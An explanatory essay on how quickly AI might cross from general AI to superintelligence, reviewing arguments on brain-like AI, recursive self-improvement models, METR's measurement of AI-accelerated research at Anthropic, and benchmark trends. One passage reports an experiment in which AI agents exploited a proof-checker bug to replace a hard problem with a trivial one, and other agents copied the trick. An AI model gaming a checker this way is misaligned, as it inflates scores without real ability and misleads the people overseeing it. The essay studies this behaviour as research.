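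Byrnes estimates that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the first impressive brain-like AI from superintelligence. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models. He expects the research to take between zero and two years. At the low end, one training run could take the system from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, perhaps within a week. This short timeline doesn't require AI to improve itself, though self-improvement could shorten it further.

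Byrnes bases this on how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models imitate human writing, so they become useful early, but he thinks imitation makes it hard for them to go far beyond existing knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to work out almost everything for itself. Most of the research would go into getting it to human level, and the same method could then take it further. Byrnes compares it with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting the program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman took little more.

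Byrnes counts the 30 person-years from when people first see that the new AI matters, which depends partly on how good other AI already is. Suppose the new AI gains 10 points of ability a month and becomes superintelligent at 200. If it overtakes language models at 80 points, people have 12 months' notice. If language models are better and it overtakes them only at 180, people have two months' notice. The interval can therefore be short because the new AI's ability jumps, or because it improves steadily but people notice it late.

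Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment below the essay that weaker and more expensive versions would come first. Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. Greenblatt expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on such a card, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Developers could also combine early versions with language models, which would spread the gains over a longer period. A simple idea can also take years to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but researchers needed many years to get them this far.

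He also questions the AlphaZero comparison. He estimates that going from a skilled human's level at Go to a strongly superhuman level takes roughly 30 to 300 times more computing power. For AI that matches top humans more generally, he expects smaller gains from each tenfold increase in computing power. At the rate he suggests, the same improvement would take about 38,000 times more computing power.

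Byrnes replies in the essay that a slow transition needs a bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive things but stops it from becoming superintelligent, even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't see what that would be. Greenblatt answers that the bottleneck is inefficiency. Early versions might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a brain to match top experts, and removing that waste would take time.

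The brain's evolution doesn't settle whether a missing ability could cause a sudden jump. Evolution could build the brain's algorithm only through steps that were each useful, which suggests that partial versions would work too. But engineers who copy the finished design piece by piece may find that it does very little until they add the last piece.

Greenblatt's case seems stronger if companies will pay for large, inefficient systems, as they already do. Byrnes's case is stronger if language models are better at everything early versions of the new kind of AI can do, because companies would then have little reason to pay for those versions. Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools. The Riemann proof makes that harder to believe, and a language model that can do research might help find the new kind of AI.

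### A threshold before general AI or after it

In all these arguments, the important change comes at or before strong general AI. Chimpanzees lack general intelligence and humans have it, so the difference between them can't show that another jump lies above the human level. Goertzel and Ruthenis also describe the step from narrower AI to general AI. Byrnes's interval starts when a new kind of AI first seems relevant, which could be before it is general.

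A jump to general AI could still carry a system past the threshold for superintelligence. Yudkowsky pointed out in the 2021 debate that engineers can't make a human brain a hundred times larger, but they might be able to scale up a working AI that much by giving it a hundred times as many chips. If they already had the chips, the system might pass through strong general AI too quickly for anyone to study it at that stage. The sharp line would then fall below strong general AI, and the fast move from there to superintelligence wouldn't show that superintelligence needs a further ability.

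If the chips weren't available, the same jump might produce a general AI no better than an ordinary professional. Progress from there to superintelligence could be smooth and take years.

### What a further step above general intelligence would require

A separate jump to superintelligence is more plausible if superintelligent thinking differs in kind from human thinking, as in Bostrom's idea of a quality superintelligence.

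Ruthenis's argument supports a sharp jump to general AI, but it makes a second jump, to superintelligence, less likely. If human reasoning is already universal, a more intelligent system can have more speed and memory, or use its reasoning more skilfully, but it has no higher form of reasoning to acquire. People who can't hold a problem in their heads can use pen and paper.

Goertzel disagrees that people are fully general in practice. He says any real system, including a person, has limited time and memory and so will be unacceptably slow at learning some things. He also thinks it quite unlikely that people have the highest possible level of general intelligence. LeCun's example of the scrambled optic nerve supports the same point. A person who can't rewire their own vision lacks that ability, even if the reason is, as Ruthenis might reply, that the reasoning part of the brain can't rewrite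 the visual part.

Differences in speed and memory can also matter as much as differences in kind. The first version of the Riemann proof has 17 million lines. A person who checked one line a minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 140 years to finish. A team of 140 could do it in a year, but none of them would have followed the whole argument. An AI that could hold the whole proof in mind might notice connections that no member of the team would see.

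This example supports the claim that a system could be superior in quality, but not that it would become so suddenly. As its memory grew, the system could understand slightly longer arguments each month without a new ability appearing at any point. Goertzel's view that generality comes in degrees is also compatible with gradual improvement.

A second threshold would need an ability that people lack, that opens up many fields at once, and that becomes useful only when a system is already general. Nobody has identified one with confidence. This isn't strong evidence that none exists, because such an ability might be hard to foresee. Ngo doubts that anyone could have predicted how much culture would benefit chimpanzees without having seen an example of it.

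Byrnes lists several advantages that AI could have over people, including cloning itself and merging what the clones learn. But developers could use many of these advantages before AI reaches human level, to make up for its weaknesses, and those advantages wouldn't cause a separate jump later. Sharing discoveries between copies is a better candidate for a sudden jump, because it has little value until the copies can make useful discoveries.

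The ability to do AI research is another candidate, since a system that is good enough at it can help build its successor. In an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the investor Jaan Tallinn described Yudkowsky's view as a "pit of generality", in which an AI that gets close enough to the edge is bound to keep improving. Yudkowsky agreed that this was very probably true of an AI that becomes capable enough, unless its designers prevent it, and thought that point should not be far above human level. That would put a threshold between strong general AI and superintelligence, though its sharpness would depend on how much each improvement helped with the next.

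## How fast AI that improves AI would cross the gap

In recursive self-improvement, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up the research further. This could turn strong general AI into superintelligence without a jump in ability, because each improvement might be small.

The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others use it only for AI that does the whole job alone. By the looser definition, the process began years ago, when researchers first used one generation of models to write code for the next.

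### The loop and its slowest step

An AI company puts researchers, computing power, data and money into research and gets back better training methods and models. The models can then do some of the research. If a new method halves the computing power needed to run a model, the company can also run twice as many copies on the same chips.

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways for AI to improve later AI. First, it can write better code and design better chips. Second, it can produce proofs, tools and worked solutions that help train its successors. AlphaZero improved in this second way, since its design stayed the same. Third, groups of AIs can divide up the work, which frees resources for further specialists. They point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food.

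Each round of AI improving AI takes at least as long as the steps that can't be sped up. Suppose a company needs 12 months to produce a new model: nine for research and three for a final training run that can't be shortened. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the next model takes 3.9 months, and even if AI makes it a thousand times faster, the next model still takes just over three.

### A growth equation

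A simple equation shows how the strength of the feedback affects the crossing:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = a\,I^{k}$$

Here $I$ is the AI's ability, and $a$ is its growth rate at the start, when $I$ is 1. The exponent $k$ describes how much present ability helps with further progress. If $k$ is 0, greater ability doesn't help at all and $I$ rises in a straight line. The time to reach a level $I$ is

$$t = \frac{I^{\,1-k}-1}{a(1-k)} \quad (k \neq 1), \qquad t = \frac{\ln I}{a} \quad (k = 1)$$

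Suppose that strong general AI is at 1 and superintelligence is at 100. The table gives times in units of $1/a$.

| $k$ | From 1 to 10 | From 10 to 100 | Total | Share of time in the second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 13.7 | 18 | 76% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 9% |

Each tenfold step takes $10^{1-k}$ times as long as the one before, so later steps get shorter only if $k$ is above 1. To leave few systems in the middle, $k$ would have to be well above 1, as it is for black holes that grow by the square rule. With $k$ at 1.1, the second step still takes 79% as long as the first.

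Converting these units into years requires a starting pace. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. These multiply to 11.25-fold annual growth in effective compute, which they round down to tenfold. If $I$ is effective compute and starts growing at that pace, $a$ is 2.3 per year. The hundredfold rise then takes nearly eight years with $k$ at 0.5, two years with $k$ at 1, and five months with $k$ at 2, of which the second tenfold step takes two weeks.

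Nobody knows whether a hundredfold rise in effective compute would turn strong general AI into superintelligence. The value of $k$ also depends on what $I$ measures. If ability is proportional to effective compute, a tenfold increase in compute produces a tenfold increase in ability. But if each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points to ability, then ability rises linearly while compute grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues consider both patterns possible, as well as anything in between.

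When $k = 2$, the equation also predicts infinite ability at time $1/a$, which no real system could reach. Genewein and colleagues expect this kind of growth, called hyperbolic, to run into limits and bend into an S-shaped curve. Where the curve flattens can matter more than how steeply it rose. If ability levels off at 50, the system never reaches 100, no matter how fast it was improving at 20.

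### Returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who study the automation of AI research, measure the strength of the feedback by the returns to software research. The measure, $r$, is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose that a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI does all its research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. With $S$ for efficiency, $R$ for total research effort so far, and suitable units,

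$$S = R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = r\,S^{\,2-1/r}$$

This is the growth equation with $k = 2 - 1/r$. If $r$ is 1, growth is exponential. If $r$ is 2, then $k$ is 1.5 and each tenfold step takes about a third as long as the last. If $r$ is 0.5, then $k$ is 0 and each step takes ten times as long as the last, even though AI is doing all the research.

This model ignores experiments' need for computing power, which would slow the loop. It also assumes that better software only adds more researchers. If it made them smarter too, growth could be faster.

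The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that accelerating growth would last. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, which would make $r$ fall as researchers use up the easy improvements. He also argues that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and that large increases in computing power and data may produce much smaller increases in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad and agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption.

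The history of computer chips supports the first objection. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at their usual exponential rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They reply that a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips away from other work, or in a little over a year by waiting for effective compute to grow that much. But a company can move its chips into research only once, and Genewein and colleagues accept that their reply covers only the thinking part of research, not the experiments.

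### Four routes to superintelligence

Recursive self-improvement is one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. Developers could follow several at once, and progress on one could help with the others.

**Scaling** means using more computing power, larger models and more data. Extrapolating from its past growth suggests that crossing the gap would take years. Growth in spending is the hardest part to sustain, since growing 2.5-fold a year means increasing about a hundredfold in five years. Even if spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would cut the cost of a given job to about a quarter each year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

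**A new kind of AI** could cross the gap very quickly if it ran on existing chips, as Byrnes expects of brain-like AI. If it needed new hardware, someone would first have to build factories to make it. Genewein and colleagues think such breakthroughs are nearly impossible to predict.

**Groups of AIs** could also cross the gap quickly if the chips were already in place. Genewein and colleagues' standard is 200,000 expert-years of work in one year. A developer able to run 2,000 expert-level copies at human speed would need a hundred times as many to meet it, which would take two years if the number grew tenfold each year. A developer who could already run 200,000 would meet it as soon as the copies reached expert level. Both cases assume that the copies' work adds up perfectly.

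**Recursive self-improvement** has the widest range of outcomes. It could be the fastest route if $k$ is well above 1. If returns fall quickly, it could stall, and developers would have to rely on the other three routes.

### What could slow the crossing

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible sources of friction. They treat the size of each as an open question.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
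|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new training material | Simulations and AI-generated data |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Income from AI and more efficient methods |
| Current methods | Large neural networks turn out to be insufficient | New methods, which existing AI may help to find |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
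| New concepts | AI trained on human ideas may not form its own | Learning from experiments and sensor data |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability above human level quickly enough | AI that creates and marks tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the problem of new concepts by imagining a modern AI model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and electromagnetism. If AI has to learn new concepts through physical experiments, its progress will depend on how fast chemical and biological processes run. This would slow medicine more than AI research, where many experiments run on computers. AI research still needs chips,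 though, and AI can't make a chip factory run as fast as software.

A self-improvement loop also needs a reliable way to tell whether each new version is better. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some objected and eventually staged a boycott. If a company had used that checker to guide self-improvement, its AI's scores would have risen quickly without the AI getting better at mathematics.

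In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with it.

### Estimates of the crossing time

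*AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a scenario in which AI becomes a superhuman programmer in early 2027 and a superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario assumes that automated researchers speed up progress many times over and that no bottleneck cancels the gain.

Its authors later moved their expected dates back. More recently, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress was several months ahead of the original timeline. But a forecast can be wrong about when the self-improvement loop begins and right about how long it then takes, or the other way round. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to create its successor with no human involvement. His estimate covers only when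 people could become unnecessary to the process, and superintelligence might follow soon afterwards or much later.

Davidson thinks that AI able to match top human researchers could lead to a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. If that leap is measured in effective compute, it equals three years of growth at the usual tenfold a year. If algorithms alone produced it, it would equal more than six years of their usual threefold growth. Transformer also cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could make progress 2 to 20 times faster. A crossing that would otherwise take ten years would then take between six months and five years.

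MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the number of AI researchers a company can run grows 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold and the computing power each model needs falls tenfold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than before.

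MacAskill and Moorhouse assume in their forecast that these trends last until AI research effort matches that of humans, but they expect some slowing. They think effective compute for training could grow another ten-million-fold over a decade, an average of fivefold a year, which is about half the recent rate. They also expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Those two fields might therefore lag even if AI became far better than people at AI research within months.

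### How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI now does much of the routine work at Anthropic. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's production systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic cautions that these figures probably overstate the gain.

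The Los Angeles Times reports that by September Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research on its models. "Leading" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much worse at choosing which goals to pursue.

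Faster engineering speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller amount. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times faster makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the work, experiments also need computing power, and some progress comes from larger training runs and better data.

Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff to produce *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that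 METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old pace.

The estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the tests favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, according to a statement quoted in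 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier company report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

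A doubled pace doesn't by itself show that $k$ is above 1, because a new training method could raise the pace once without changing the strength of the feedback. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of ability. Two straight lines fit the data best, with the steeper one for reasoning models, which suggests that a change of method caused much of the acceleration. If self-improvement were driving progress with $k$ above 1, the pace would keep rising as models got better.

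METR sees some signs of this. It thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since then. It also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. One year of faster progress is too short a record to distinguish a lasting feedback loop from a single change of pace. But a speed-up of 1.2 or less, a reasonable guess earlier, now looks too low for Anthropic.

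### Smooth growth and slow institutions

Smooth growth can look abrupt to an organisation that measures it too rarely. Suppose $k$ is 2 and $1/a$ is ten years. Ability starts at 1, reaches 5 after eight years and 10 after nine. An agency that measures it once a year would see slow progress for most of a decade. Ability would then rise from 10 to 100, the level of superintelligence, between one measurement and the next.

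A second agency that took monthly measurements from the end of year nine would record 10, 10.9, 12, 13.3, 15, 17, 20, 24, 30, 40, 60 and 120. Ability never more than doubles from one month to the next. Both agencies would be measuring the same growth, but only the second would have a chance to act while AI's ability was between 10 and 100.

Measuring more often helps only if people can also decide quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People wouldn't think any faster, so it would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

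Anthropic has already struggled to judge when its own AI crossed a threshold. Rodriguez explains that the company set one at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. It plans to monitor its AI development more closely and make its models harder to steal by then. In August 2026, it reported that it didn't think its models had reached that point. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the time METR published the review, Anthropic had finished training two newer models.

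## What measured progress past human level shows

AI has already passed human level at many individual tasks. In most games, it took decades to go from the level of an ordinary person to that of the best person. If this human range were a thin band on a much longer scale of ability, AI would have crossed it almost at once.

### From beginner to champion

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) defines the human range as running from a rating of 800, typical of a beginner, to the highest rating any person has held. A program reached 800 in about 1957, and another, Rybka, passed the human record in 2006. AI Impacts, a project that studies past technology for clues about the future of AI, worked out similar ranges for other tasks.

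| Task | Start of the range | End of the range | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner's rating, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | 49 years |
| Draughts | Can beat novices, about 1956 | Draws with the world champion, 1994 | 38 years |
| Go | Better than a beginner, by 1987 | Better than the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Can beat a new player, 1998 | Beats a strong professional, December 2018 | About 21 years |
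| Recognising images | Better than untrained people, 2012 | Better than a trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

Most of the endpoints are rough. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives only a minimum time, because early Go programs didn't play in tournaments and had no ratings. In draughts, Grace ends the range at a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) ends the range at a win over a player who came 13th in that year's championship standings. An earlier article, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), mostly agreed with critics who said AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person.

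AI took three years to cross the human performance range in image classification, but this result has the weakest human comparison. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses the median score of five people who tried the test as its untrained level, and the better score of two people who had studied the categories as its trained level. Nobody classifies images competitively, so the best possible human score may be higher than the trained level.

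AI can come close to expert level and still take many years to reach it. The first program to detect diabetic eye disease, in 1996, was only slightly worse than specialists. Johnson says in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* that programs took about ten years to catch up, but the article's dates show that they matched specialists in 2016, twenty years after the first program.

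Chess programs kept improving at about the same pace after they passed human level. Their ratings rose by about 43 points a year while they were crossing the human range, and by about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the best program reached 3558. The early ratings are unreliable, so the comparison is only approximate.

The chess record also allows a rough estimate of how long programs took to go from better than the best person to far better. If "far better" means scoring ten times as many points as the champion in a long match, programs needed a lead of about 400 rating points, which took seven or eight years to build at 47 points a year. If it means scoring three times as many points, they needed three or four years.

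In 2007 researchers proved that draughts ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, so no program can be far better than a player who rarely makes a mistake.

These histories are only partly relevant to general AI. Each covers one narrow task, and no chess program designed its successor, so they are weak evidence about how fast AI would improve once it did much of the research.

### Sudden jumps in other technologies

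AI Impacts also looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. For each record, such as the longest bridge span, the researchers extended the past trend and counted how many years early an advance came. Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600, and reached 800 five years later. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends. The researchers found 88 jumps that each equaled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, including 39 that equaled more than a century. But the data before many of these jumps were too patchy to show what progress to expect. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a century that clearly stood out from the earlier trend.

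The true rate is probably lower, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It includes a guess that about four of them would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten clear cases, of which nuclear weapons are the most dramatic. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT because they used a new physical process. AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak.

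The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't compete with ships on that route until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Similarly, an AI that lacks one ability needed for a job could improve for years at the rest of it, then suddenly become much better than people at the whole job when it gains that ability.

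Whether there was a jump can also depend on the choice of measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words. This was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

How far ahead of its time an advance was also depends on the trend used for comparison. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was accelerating towards a limit in the late 1860s, as the data also suggest.

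Two of AI Impacts' case studies were about AI, and neither contained a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous pace. One covered chess from 1984 to 2018. The other covered AlexNet, the program that made neural networks the standard method of image recognition in 2012. AlexNet cut the best error rate on the ImageNet test from about 26% to 15.3% in a year. That was roughly four years' progress at the previous pace, though there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

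AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument for expecting a large jump in AI, but treats the question as open. The survey is a good reason to start out doubtful about such jumps. It can't rule one out, since nuclear weapons show that a new principle occasionally produces one.

### Tests that AI passed within months

Recent AI has gone from failing some tests to nearly perfect scores much faster than programs crossed the human range in games. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is one example. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reported that the best score on the benchmark rose from about 10% to 25% between January and October 2025. On its hardest section, Tier 4, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's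 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores came from the software around the model, so a change of setup could be mistaken for a jump in the model's ability.

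In forecasting, AI has caught up with a small group of experts. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in spring 2025 but by 0.26 in summer 2026, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* treats as a statistical tie.

A test score can jump even when ability improves steadily. Most tests contain questions within a limited range of difficulty, so a steadily improving model scores almost nothing, then climbs steeply, and then gets nearly everything right. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that AI has taken months to master tests that were meant to stay difficult for years.

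Scores also stop at 100%. A model that gets 97.6% on FrontierMath can gain at most 2.4 points, however much better it becomes. On ARC-AGI-3, a perfect score shows only that AI can do what people could already do. The ceiling can make progress seem to slow. In *Performance trends in AI*, srconstantin (2017) first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing, then corrected this. Accuracy was rising by less each year because it was nearing 100%, but the logarithm of the error rate was still falling steadily.

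### How a measure can create a jump

An all-or-nothing score can turn steady progress into an apparent jump. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a mistake at any step ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. If the chance of getting each step right is $p$, the chance of finishing the whole task is

$$P = p^{50}$$

At 90% reliability per step, the system completes the whole task 0.5% of the time. At 99%, it completes the task about 60% of the time. Observers who see only whole tasks would say the system went from useless to useful, although its reliability per step rose by 9 percentage points.

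The table shows what happens if a system's error rate halves each year. The last column gives the number of steps at which the system has an even chance of success.

| Year | Errors per 100 steps | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Task length at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 1 | 5 | 8% | 14 steps |
| 2 | 2.5 | 28% | 27 steps |
| 3 | 1.25 | 53% | 55 steps |
| 4 | 0.625 | 73% | 111 steps |

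The same progress looks like a steep climb in the third column and a steady doubling in the fourth.

A real jump is also possible in this example. Suppose a system with 90% reliability learns to check its work and fixes nine out of ten mistakes. Its reliability rises to 99%, so one new skill raises its success rate from 0.5% to about 60%.

AI researchers have argued over this distinction. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost nothing right on some arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then did much better.

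The next year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring caused most of these jumps. An answer to a sum usually counts as right only if every digit is right, so a sum is like a task with several steps. When they gave credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. They also made image-recognition models seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them strictly enough.

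Later work found that scoring isn't the whole explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, and then they started to improve, even when the scoring gave partial credit. So some abilities do seem to have a starting threshold, although improvement beyond it may be steady.

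Which kind of scoring is better depends on its purpose. Partial credit is better for forecasting, because it can reveal progress before a model completes any tasks. But a customer who needs all 50 steps gets little from a system that usually fails at one of them, so usefulness can jump even if reliability improves smoothly.

### Task lengths and capability scores

METR, the evaluator that assessed Anthropic's progress, avoids some of these problems by measuring the length of tasks AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's "time horizon" as how long people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This is like the last column of the table above, but in hours instead of steps. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three tests because no single one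 was both easy enough for early models and hard enough for later ones.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these time horizons for software tasks:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure was double that of the leading model two months earlier, but it may not show a real jump. METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the test. By May 2026 a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable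 with the test's tasks.

In November, METR released *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgment. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff didn't find any of the designs useful. Even so, newer models were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

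The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Thirteen reasoning models held the record in turn between then and June 2026. The largest gain from one record to the next was 6 points, which would take about five months at that rate but took three. No other gain was much more than 3 points, which is about the size of the uncertainty in a single score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling of the pace to April 2024, but the score did not leap suddenly.

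The index also shows a limit of AI Impacts' survey, which counts only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress. At 14 points a year, that is 140 points. The index rose 36 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so the survey wouldn't have counted that whole rise as a jump even if it had come in a single release.

Neither measure shows how large each improvement in ability is. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no known scale on which one extra point always means the same gain in ability, as one degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that about five index points have corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. A rise of 14 index points a year therefore corresponds to a time horizon that grows about sevenfold each year. The same models'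 progress is a straight line on a graph of the index and an exponential curve on a graph of the time horizon.

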